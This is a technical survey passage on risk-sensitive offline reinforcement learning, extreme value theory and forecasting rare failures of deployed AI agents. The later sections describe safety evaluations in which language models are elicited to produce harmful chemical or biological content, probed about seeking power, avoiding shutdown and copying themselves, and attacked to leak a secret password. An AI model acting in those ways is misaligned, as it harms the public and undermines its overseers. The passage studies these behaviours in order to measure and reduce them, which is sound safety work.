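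Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use C* to bound the data needed for a whole family of risk measures. For costs, an optimized certainty equivalent is the smallest value, over all numbers b, of

b + average of g(C − b),

where the function g sets the penalty for costs above b. Choosing g(x) = max(x, 0)/τ gives the tail mean, and the best b is then VaR. Choosing g(x) = (e^(βx) − 1)/β gives the entropic risk, (1/β) × log(average of e^(βC)), in which the weight of a cost grows exponentially with its size.

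For the tail mean of the total cost, their method comes within ε of the best policy with a number of runs proportional to

C* × S × H⁴/(τ²ε²),

apart from logarithms. Here S is the number of states, H is the number of steps, and each step costs at most 1. Making τ ten times smaller thus requires 100 times as many runs, whereas judging a fixed policy from its own runs takes only ten times as many.

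The extra factor may come from the proof. Its safety margin allows for the full range of g, up to H/τ, although g is above zero in only about a fraction τ of runs when b is VaR. Wang and colleagues' lower bound doesn't settle this, because for the tail mean it equals zero whenever τ is below 1 − 1/(2H).

### Risk of the total and risk at every step

The discussion so far has concerned the tail mean of a run's total cost, but many theoretical papers apply the risk measure at every step instead. Working backwards from the end of the run, they replace the average future cost at each step with the average over the worst share τ of next states.

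Suppose a run has five steps, and each goes wrong independently with probability 10%. The run's total is D if all five go wrong and zero otherwise. All five go wrong in an average of one run in 100,000, so the tail mean of the total at τ = 0.10 is D/10,000.

Applying the risk measure at every step, working backwards from the last, gives a risk of D, which is 10,000 times the tail mean of the total. After four failures, the worst 10% of outcomes at the last step is the disaster, so the risk in that state is D. After three failures, the worst 10% of next states is the state with risk D, so the risk is again D. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the start.

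The stricter measure can make sense if nobody may ever enter a dangerous state, but it depends on events that logs rarely contain. Suppose a run has 20 steps, and the last decision, after 19 failures, determines whether the disaster happens. A log needs about 10^19 runs to include that decision once, yet C* is only 2 if the logging policy picks each of two actions half the time.

This conflicts with a second bound from Wang and colleagues, which is for risk applied at every step and grows only with powers of H and 1/τ. It doesn't conflict with their bound for the total cost.

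A simulator that can start in any state avoids the difficulty by sampling the last decision directly. Mortensen and Talebi (2026) assume such a simulator in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. They prove that learning a good policy takes a number of samples at least proportional to G²/τ², where G is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. They compare this with an earlier lower bound proportional to G⁴/τ for small τ. Ignoring constants, the new bound is larger only if τ is below 1/G², which is 1 in 10,000 for an effective horizon of 100 steps.

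For a fixed horizon, however, the number of samples required can't keep growing as 1/τ². The bound we used for the robot, from *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, implies that n samples per state and action estimate a one-step tail mean to within about G/√(nτ). Working backwards adds up at most G such errors, and choosing actions from the estimated values multiplies the result by at most 2G, so a number of samples proportional to G⁶/τ is enough. Mortensen and Talebi's theorem fixes the risk measure before the constants, so the constants may depend on τ, and for very small τ they must.

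Mortensen and Talebi also prove that no finite number of samples can guarantee a good policy if only the worst possible outcome counts, because any sample can miss a rare enough outcome.

Estimating entropic risk takes a lot of data for a different reason. With β = 1, a run with a cost of 10 has a weight of e^10, about 22,000. If all other runs have zero cost, one such run in 22,000 doubles the average of e^(βC), so a log needs about 22,000 runs to include one. In *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) prove a lower bound of this kind on the amount of logged data needed. With β = 1, their bound is about 220 times the corresponding bound for average cost at a horizon of 10 steps, and 1.2 million times at 20 steps.

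They assume that each record in the log is drawn independently, which is easier to analyse than the linked steps of real runs. The amount of data that guarantees their own method will succeed also depends on how rarely the best policy visits its least common state. The 20-step example shows why such a dependence can matter when risk applies at every step.

| Source | Data | Risk applied to | How the requirement grows |
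|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Logged runs | Total cost, tail mean | 1/τ² is enough |
| Earlier bound in Mortensen and Talebi | Simulator | Every step, tail mean | At least 1/τ |
| Mortensen and Talebi | Simulator | Every step, tail mean | At least 1/τ², with constants that may depend on τ |
| Bahrami and colleagues | Independent logged records | Every step, entropic risk | At least exponentially with the horizon |

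### Training on violations or on severity

The choice of target also affects what a learner can find out from each run. Under a limit on the violation probability, each run counts only as a violation or not, so no single run can dominate the training, however far it exceeds the threshold. But making a run less severe doesn't count as an improvement unless the run crosses the threshold.

In the list of 20 runs from the first section, c was 25 and one run was a near miss with a cost of 14. Reducing that cost to 9 leaves p unchanged but lowers the tail mean at τ = 0.20 from 36 to 34.75. A tail mean can therefore guide a learner before any run crosses the threshold, as long as VaR is below c. But a single run with a cost of 1,000 would outweigh all the others.

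Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) show how to train on such a target in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. If b is fixed, the tail mean becomes an ordinary average of max(C − b, 0)/τ, which standard algorithms can reduce. Their method alternates between improving the policy and adjusting b, and it learns by interaction rather than from logs.

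Lee and colleagues apply the risk measure to the rewards of single steps, pooled over time, so their target differs from both the tail mean of the total reward and risk applied backwards through time. This target would add little on benchmark tasks where each step costs 0 or 1, because the tail mean of such a cost depends only on the probability that it is 1.

Training on the tail mean of the total cost requires the learner to track the cost so far. Wang and colleagues do this by adding the remaining budget to the state. Training under a limit on how often the total exceeds c requires the same addition.

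Wang and Zhang extend yes-or-no safety labels to future steps. Their classifier first labels each state as safe or unsafe. It then labels a state as safe for k steps if the log shows a safe move from it to a state that is safe for k − 1 steps. A car heading for a wall is labeled unsafe before it hits anything, so a near miss is informative even though its cost is zero. The labels stay at 0 or 1 however far ahead the violation lies, whereas in methods that discount the future by 5% a step, a violation 100 steps away keeps only 0.6% of its weight.

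In a test with a simulated car and one obstacle, Wang and Zhang compared the classifier with a numerical solution. The classifier wrongly marked 0.42% of the doomed states as safe and 0.62% of the safe states as doomed. FISOR, an earlier method that uses discounting, was less accurate overall. It marked 5.5% of the safe states as doomed, but none of the doomed states as safe.

On 17 DSRL tasks with a cost limit of 10, Wang and Zhang's policies stayed within the limit every time, with an average cost of about 0.3 to 0.4 per run. These results don't include the violation probability that the method is designed to reduce, which can't be determined from an average cost. Wang and Zhang's method "certifies" an action when a learned safety score exceeds 0.99, not when a confidence bound holds.

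### Logs without violations

Some logs contain no violations because people prevented them. If an operator stops a robot just before each collision, 3,000 runs without a collision certify a collision rate below 1 in 1,000 for the robot with its operator, but not for the robot alone. The logs record no cost for the last state before each intervention, although a collision may already have been unavoidable without the operator.

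In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed all unsafe data from the logs of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, keeping 100 unsafe samples per task for checks. Existing methods treated all remaining data as equally safe and optimized for reward. One of them, FISOR, exceeded an average cost of 10 on all 17 tasks.

Their method, PROCO, replaces the missing violations with two other sources. The first is a written description of what counts as unsafe, which a language model turns into a cost function. The language model is instructed to be stricter than the description, so that states close to danger also count as unsafe. The second is a model of how the robot moves, which PROCO learns from the safe runs. PROCO starts from logged states, simulates a few steps with some random variation in the actions, and keeps the runs that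 end in a violation. A learner can then identify which logged states lead to violations.

| Method on logs without violations | Tasks with average cost of 10 or less | Average cost | Average reward (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 107 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 of 17 | 6 | 0.14 |

Safety improved, but the reward fell by nearly three-quarters. Safety got much worse without the movement model, and also when the language model wrote a cost function no stricter than the description. Longer simulations made navigation less safe, because errors in the movement model accumulate. Cost functions written by DeepSeek R1 led to less safe policies than those written by GPT o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

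PROCO's theoretical guarantees depend on assumptions about the movement model that safe runs can't confirm. One version assumes that the true motion lies within the range of predictions from several fitted models, even in dangerous states that the log doesn't contain.

The cost function must label all 100 unsafe samples correctly. If the function were written in advance and the samples were independent, a perfect score would certify that it misses fewer than 3% of such unsafe states. But when a function fails, PROCO sends the result to the language model, which writes another. The same 100 samples are then used both to select the cost function and to evaluate it, so a valid certificate would require new unsafe samples.

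## Language-model agents: extrapolating to failures not yet seen

A log may contain no violations only because it is too short. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If 3,000 test runs contain no violations, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1 in 1,000 on the violation rate, and a billion runs at that rate would produce about a million violations.

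We can estimate the probability and severity of failures worse than any in the log by extrapolating, provided that the costs of moderately bad runs follow a regular pattern and the pattern continues past the worst logged run. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies such patterns.

### Fitting a curve to the worst runs

We start by choosing a high threshold u and keeping only the runs that cost more. The amount by which a run exceeds u is its excess, y. In the 1970s, Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved that for most common distributions, excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto curve:

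P(C > u + y, given C > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ is the scale parameter, and the shape parameter ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law with tail index a = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, the tail ends at a maximum cost.

Next we estimate ξ and σ from the excesses. Multiplying the fitted curve by the share of runs above u gives the probability of any higher cost, including costs beyond the log. For the tail mean, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, give the formula

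tail mean ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], with s = P(C > u)/τ,

which holds if VaR is above u and ξ is below 1 but not zero.

The threshold must be high enough for the curve to describe the excesses accurately, but raising it leaves fewer excesses to fit. Lam and Mottet (2015) note in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* that no theorem establishes how high is high enough.

Suppose an agent that pays invoices has a log of 10,000 runs, and 100 of them cost more than u = €1,000. If the tail above u is a pure power law, σ equals ξu and the curve simplifies to (x/u)^(−1/ξ) for a cost x. The Hill estimator, the standard estimate of ξ, is then the average of log(C/u) over those 100 runs, where C is the cost of a run. If the estimate is 0.5, its standard error is about ξ/√100 = 0.05, and the usual 95% interval is 0.4 to 0.6.

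| | ξ = 0.4 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail index | 2.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Runs above €10,000, per million | 32 | 100 | 215 |
| Runs above €100,000, per million | 0.1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| VaR at τ = 0.0001 | €6,300 | €10,000 | €15,800 |
| Tail mean at τ = 0.0001 | €10,500 | €20,000 | €39,600 |
| Tail mean divided by VaR | 1.7 | 2 | 2.5 |

The ratio of the tail mean to VaR is 1/(1 − ξ), which ranges from 1.7 to 2.5. The chance of exceeding ten times the threshold varies about sevenfold, and the chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold varies 46-fold.

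The main advantage of the violation probability p was that we could estimate it by counting violations, without knowing the shape of the tail. Beyond the data there are no violations to count, so p depends on the same fitted shape as the tail mean. As with trading losses, part of p's wide range arises because it is measured as a probability rather than a cost. At a tail index of 2, doubling every cost multiplies p by four, so a sevenfold range in p corresponds to a 2.6-fold range in costs. That is close to the range for VaR and somewhat narrower than the nearly fourfold range for the tail mean.

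Counting violations still gives a certified upper bound on their probability p, but the bound stops falling once the threshold exceeds every logged run. If no logged run exceeds €10,000, the bound is 3 in 10,000 for a threshold of €10,000 and also for one of €100,000. The fitted curve gives an estimate of one in a million for the higher threshold. That is 300 times lower than the bound, and the difference depends entirely on the assumption that the curve continues beyond the logged data.

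The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 is also optimistic, because it relies on the power law being exact from €1,000 upward. Fitting σ separately by maximum likelihood triples the standard error and widens the interval to roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

### Forecasting what a language model will do

Extrapolation needs a measure that varies among the runs without violations. For language models, Jones and colleagues use the probability that a given query elicits the behaviour. A single response to a request for a dangerous recipe either contains the recipe or doesn't. But if we sample many responses, a query that the model nearly always refuses may elicit the recipe once in 1,000 attempts.

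The method converts each probability q to a score, −log(−log q), and fits a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. This is the exponential case of the generalized Pareto distribution, with the shape parameter fixed at zero. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 succeeds with probability 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast success probability is therefore 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000, 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000 and 6.5% for the riskiest in a million.

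In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and forecast the results for up to 90,000 others. They used two Anthropic models from 2024 and their untuned base versions. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

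| Forecast | Average error in powers of ten, top-ten line | Average error in powers of ten, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest success probability among the new queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set success probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts for the highest probability were within a factor of ten, the misses must often have been very large. Of the forecasts for 90,000 queries made from 900, 86% were within a factor of ten. The line leaned towards overestimating the risk, which is safer than underestimating it, but 34% of its forecasts were still too low, compared with 72% for the baseline.

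The chance of at least one harmful response can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 63%. A developer who looks only for attacks that succeed reliably would miss this risk.

Jones and colleagues ran two further tests with more realistic measures. In the first, they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in them. The average error for the highest probability fell to 0.17 powers of ten, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 0.5. In the second, they gave a model 100,000 different instructions about its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. For questions where no test instruction had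 made the model favour the misaligned answer, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. Answers to such questions may differ from what an agent does in a real task.

These forecasts all assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, although attackers adapt. They cover at most a thousandfold increase in queries and have no uncertainty estimates. Even if ten points fell exactly on a line, the slope would still be uncertain by about a third. The forecasts also predict how often a behaviour occurs, not how much harm it does, so estimating a tail mean would require a separate measure of severity.

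### Inputs that the test set lacks

The extrapolation can fail on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Their risk measure was the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

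They traced the error to several causes. Random variation in the top scores affects every model in the same way, apart from the scale of its tail, and usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. Curvature can make the forecast too high or too low. It is too low if the highest scores climb faster than a straight line. The forecast is also too low when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably miss it, but a deployment of ten billion will include about 100. As with the walking robot's freak accident, fitting a better curve can't detect this kind of input.

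Schwarzer and Niekum therefore adjust the model, rather than the forecasting method, to make forecasts more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test part, and update the model to reduce the forecast's error. This training could also reduce the error by making the model more likely to fail. In one early run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise an individual score.

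In one experiment, a small language model played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts contained none about 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 contained at least one about 94% of the time. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not trained on. Training the model only to keep the password secret reduced the error by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the forecast afterwards.

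In a second experiment, an agent crossed a grid that occasionally contained many traps. The error fell by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for higher reward reduced it about as much, by a factor of 15. Correcting the forecasts afterwards raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

Some attempts failed. A first run with an 8-billion-parameter model reduced the error by a factor of only 1.44, partly because the original error was already small. On WildChat, the first trained models stopped giving normal replies. A gentler version of the training preserved normal replies, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

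Training requires scores for deployment-sized sets, so it reduces testing only when a developer later has to forecast for many new sets. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested only the kinds of input they had trained on. A model trained this way can still have an unknown weakness on other kinds of input, and its forecast would still be too low.

### Honest intervals for the tail

Adding an uncertainty interval to such forecasts is difficult. Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile*, studied tails that are close to a power law but not exactly one. (They call ξ, not 1/ξ, the tail index.) They proved that any interval for ξ that keeps its stated coverage for every tail in a broad family of this kind must have an average length of at least a constant multiple of the largest bias that departures from a power law can cause. A log can't reveal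 this bias, because departures too small to notice among the excesses can still shift the estimate.

They account for the bias by adding an allowance, which they set to 10% of ξ as a rule of thumb. For the invoice agent, this widens the interval from 0.40–0.60 to about 0.35–0.65. Across this wider interval, the ratio of the tail mean to VaR ranges from 1.5 to 2.8, and the chance of exceeding ten times the threshold varies 20-fold instead of sevenfold.

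In simulations with 250 to 1,000 values, the ordinary 95% intervals for ξ contained the true value 51% to 92% of the time, and the wider intervals contained it 86% to 99% of the time. In one case, increasing the number of values from 250 to 1,000 reduced the ordinary interval's coverage from 88% to 73%, because the interval shrank faster than the bias. The 10% allowance, like the moment cap for trading losses, is an assumption from outside the log and needs justification.

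Lam and Mottet assume much less, only that the probability density is convex beyond some threshold, meaning that it falls ever more gently and has no bumps. All the common tail distributions satisfy this. Lam and Mottet then search for the convex tail that gives the worst value of the chosen quantity.

A short calculation shows how much the assumption gives us. Let β be the probability of a cost above u, η the height of the density at u, and ν the rate at which it is falling there. A convex density can't fall faster than a straight line with that starting slope, so the triangle under the line, with area η²/(2ν), must lie close to u. The remaining probability can lie anywhere. The worst case for any cost well above u is therefore

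P(C > x) ≤ β − η²/(2ν),

however large x is.

For a power law with a tail index of 2, the triangle holds a third of the tail's probability. If 1% of the invoice agent's runs cost more than €1,000, convexity alone allows up to 0.67% to cost more than €10,000, or even more than €10 million. Counting gives a much tighter upper bound of 0.03% if no run in the log exceeded €10,000. The tail mean has no finite upper bound, because the remaining two-thirds of the tail's probability can move to ever higher costs. Lam and Mottet prove that the worst case is infinite for any such cost without a maximum.

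Convexity is more useful for bounding the chance that a cost falls in a particular range. Lam and Mottet drew 100 logs of 200 values from a lognormal distribution and bounded the probability of landing in each unit-wide range from 4 to 10. Most of these ranges usually contain no data. Nominal 95% intervals from a fitted generalized Pareto curve contained the true probability in only 37% to 62% of logs, while the convex bounds were valid in 94% to 100%. However, the convex bounds were loose. The average bound was about five times the true probability for the range from 4 to 5, and over 600 times for the range from 9 to 10.

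They also priced an insurance contract on Danish fires that pays the part of a loss above 50 million kroner, up to a maximum of 150 million. Only seven of the 2,156 recorded losses exceeded 50 million. The convex upper bound on the average payout was 1.99 million kroner per fire, compared with 0.23 million at the top of the fitted curve's interval. The convex bound is finite only because the payout is capped. They recommend the fitted curve for getting the right order of magnitude and the convex bound when a guarantee is needed.

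### Training on a fitted tail

An order-of-magnitude estimate can be enough to guide learning. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained neural networks to hedge an option, which gives its buyer the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The seller hedges by trading the share to offset what the option may cost. In their simulation, the share price occasionally jumps, so a few runs are very expensive.

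They minimised the tail mean at τ = 0.001. With 50,000 simulated runs, the ordinary estimate uses only the worst 50. Fitting a generalized Pareto curve above a lower threshold uses more of the runs. If no threshold passes a test of fit, the method uses the ordinary estimate.

| Hedging loss | Ordinary tail mean | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios: average | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| All scenarios: 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
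| Extreme scenarios: average | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme scenarios: 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme scenarios: highest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme scenarios are the 0.1% in which the option costs the seller most before hedging. The fitted tail helped in these scenarios at every training size from 50,000 to 400,000 runs, but almost nowhere else. After 20 of the 50 rounds of training, networks trained in the two ways had about the same tail mean over all scenarios. Pérez Mendoza and Godin therefore warn that the gain in extreme scenarios does not mean an equal reduction in overall risk.

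Their fitting method also has a built-in limit. It estimates the shape as

ξ = ½ × (1 − (mean excess)²/(variance of the excesses)),

which is always below 0.5. If the invoice agent's true shape were 0.6, this estimate would stay too low however long the log became. Someone who wants to train on tails that heavy needs another method of fitting.

### Choosing which steps to test

When we can run the agent, collecting better data may be safer than extrapolating from the data we have. Tail-Influence Sampling, the method by Bourigault and colleagues that we discussed alongside the diabetes simulator, tests individual steps instead of complete runs.

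Suppose that one query to step g, such as one model call with a particular prompt, changes the estimated tail mean by an amount whose standard deviation is σ_g. After n_g queries to each step, the variance of the tail-mean estimate is approximately the sum of σ_g²/n_g. For a fixed total number of queries, the sum is smallest when

share of queries for step g = σ_g/(sum of all the σ's).

If two steps have influences of 9 and 1, the best split is 90% to 10%. With N queries, the variance is 100/N, compared with 164/N for an equal split. If the agent reaches a step often but the outcome is always the same, that step has no influence and needs almost no queries. Splitting queries by how often the agent reaches each step would still give that step many queries. On the cliff-walking task, Tail-Influence Sampling had 41% less squared error than such a split.

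The pilot sample used to estimate these influences can require a lot of sampling or give misleading estimates. In a simulated case where ten steps mattered equally, the method had four to five times the squared error of an equal split. It also did worse than an equal split for two of six language models that answered and then reconsidered exam questions. The cautious version, which bases half of the allocation on visits, had less than a tenth of the error of an equal split for all six models.

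Bourigault and colleagues also tested language models that review calculations from company reports, using questions from the FinQA dataset. A complete run of the longer review takes six model calls. According to their abstract, the cautious version's squared error is 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than that of complete runs using the same amount of computation. In the detailed results for the model Phi-4-mini, it is 1.6 to 3.4 times lower.

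Little of that gain came from targeting the tail mean. They prove that if runs with a less-than-perfect outcome are rarer than τ, the tail mean moves exactly with the ordinary mean, as it did for the walking robot. The same allocation is then best for both, and the ordinary mean is easier to learn. In the six-call reviews, an otherwise identical method that targeted the ordinary mean was clearly better in 9 of 12 settings and never clearly worse. On the exam questions, failures were more common, and when confident mistakes were heavily penalized, targeting the tail mean was clearly better in 23 of 24 settings.

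The method has to query each step separately, so it can't improve estimates from a fixed log. For some language-model agents, such queries are simple because an evaluator can rebuild the prompt for any step and sample a new response. The measured gains are in typical error, not in certified bounds.

### Testing what the log leaves out

An evaluator who has a log and can make a few new runs should choose runs that fill gaps in the log. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) proposes a way to design these runs, which it calls probes. The hardest gaps are actions that the target policy takes but the logging policy never took, as with untried treatments in intensive care.

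Their method compares how often each combination of state and action occurs under the target policy with how often it occurs in the log and probes together. The mismatch is

Σ (share under the target policy)²/(share in the combined data),

which is 1 for a perfect match and infinite if the data lack something that the target policy does. Their upper bound on the squared error of the estimated average reward is proportional to this number.

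For example, suppose an agent will use a new tool in 10% of its steps, a log of 900 runs never includes the tool, and we can run 100 probes of the same length. If the probes run the new agent unchanged, the tool makes up 1% of the combined data, and the mismatch is 0.01/0.01 + 0.81/0.99 = 1.82. If the probes use the tool at every step, its share is 10% and the mismatch is exactly 1. In practice, an agent must reach a situation where an action is possible before a probe can test it. The method accounts for this restriction and updates its model of the environment between rounds of probes.

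| Task | Logged runs | Probes | Error, log only | Error, probes run the target policy | Error, designed probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid (squared error) | 100 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.74 | 0.085 |
| Lunar landing (squared error) | 1,000 | 50 | 121 | 75 | 28 |
| Driving, from Waymo logs (root of squared error) | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

In the grid, five designed probes reduced the error far more than 400 extra runs of the old policy, which lowered the log-only error from 8.8 with 100 logged runs to 5.7 with 500. With more probes, the advantage of designed probes over running the target policy mostly disappeared in the grid. It persisted in lunar landing, where 200 designed probes gave a squared error of 24, compared with 55 for running the target policy. In one of seven driving settings, the designed probes did slightly worse.

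These results concern average reward, and Li and colleagues leave tail estimation to future work. The difference matters because their mismatch depends on how often states are visited, not on how much harm occurs in them. Suppose the target policy spends 0.1% of its steps in a dangerous state that makes up 0.01% of the log. That state adds 0.001²/0.0001 = 0.01 to the mismatch, so sending probes there would barely reduce it, even if every severe accident starts there.
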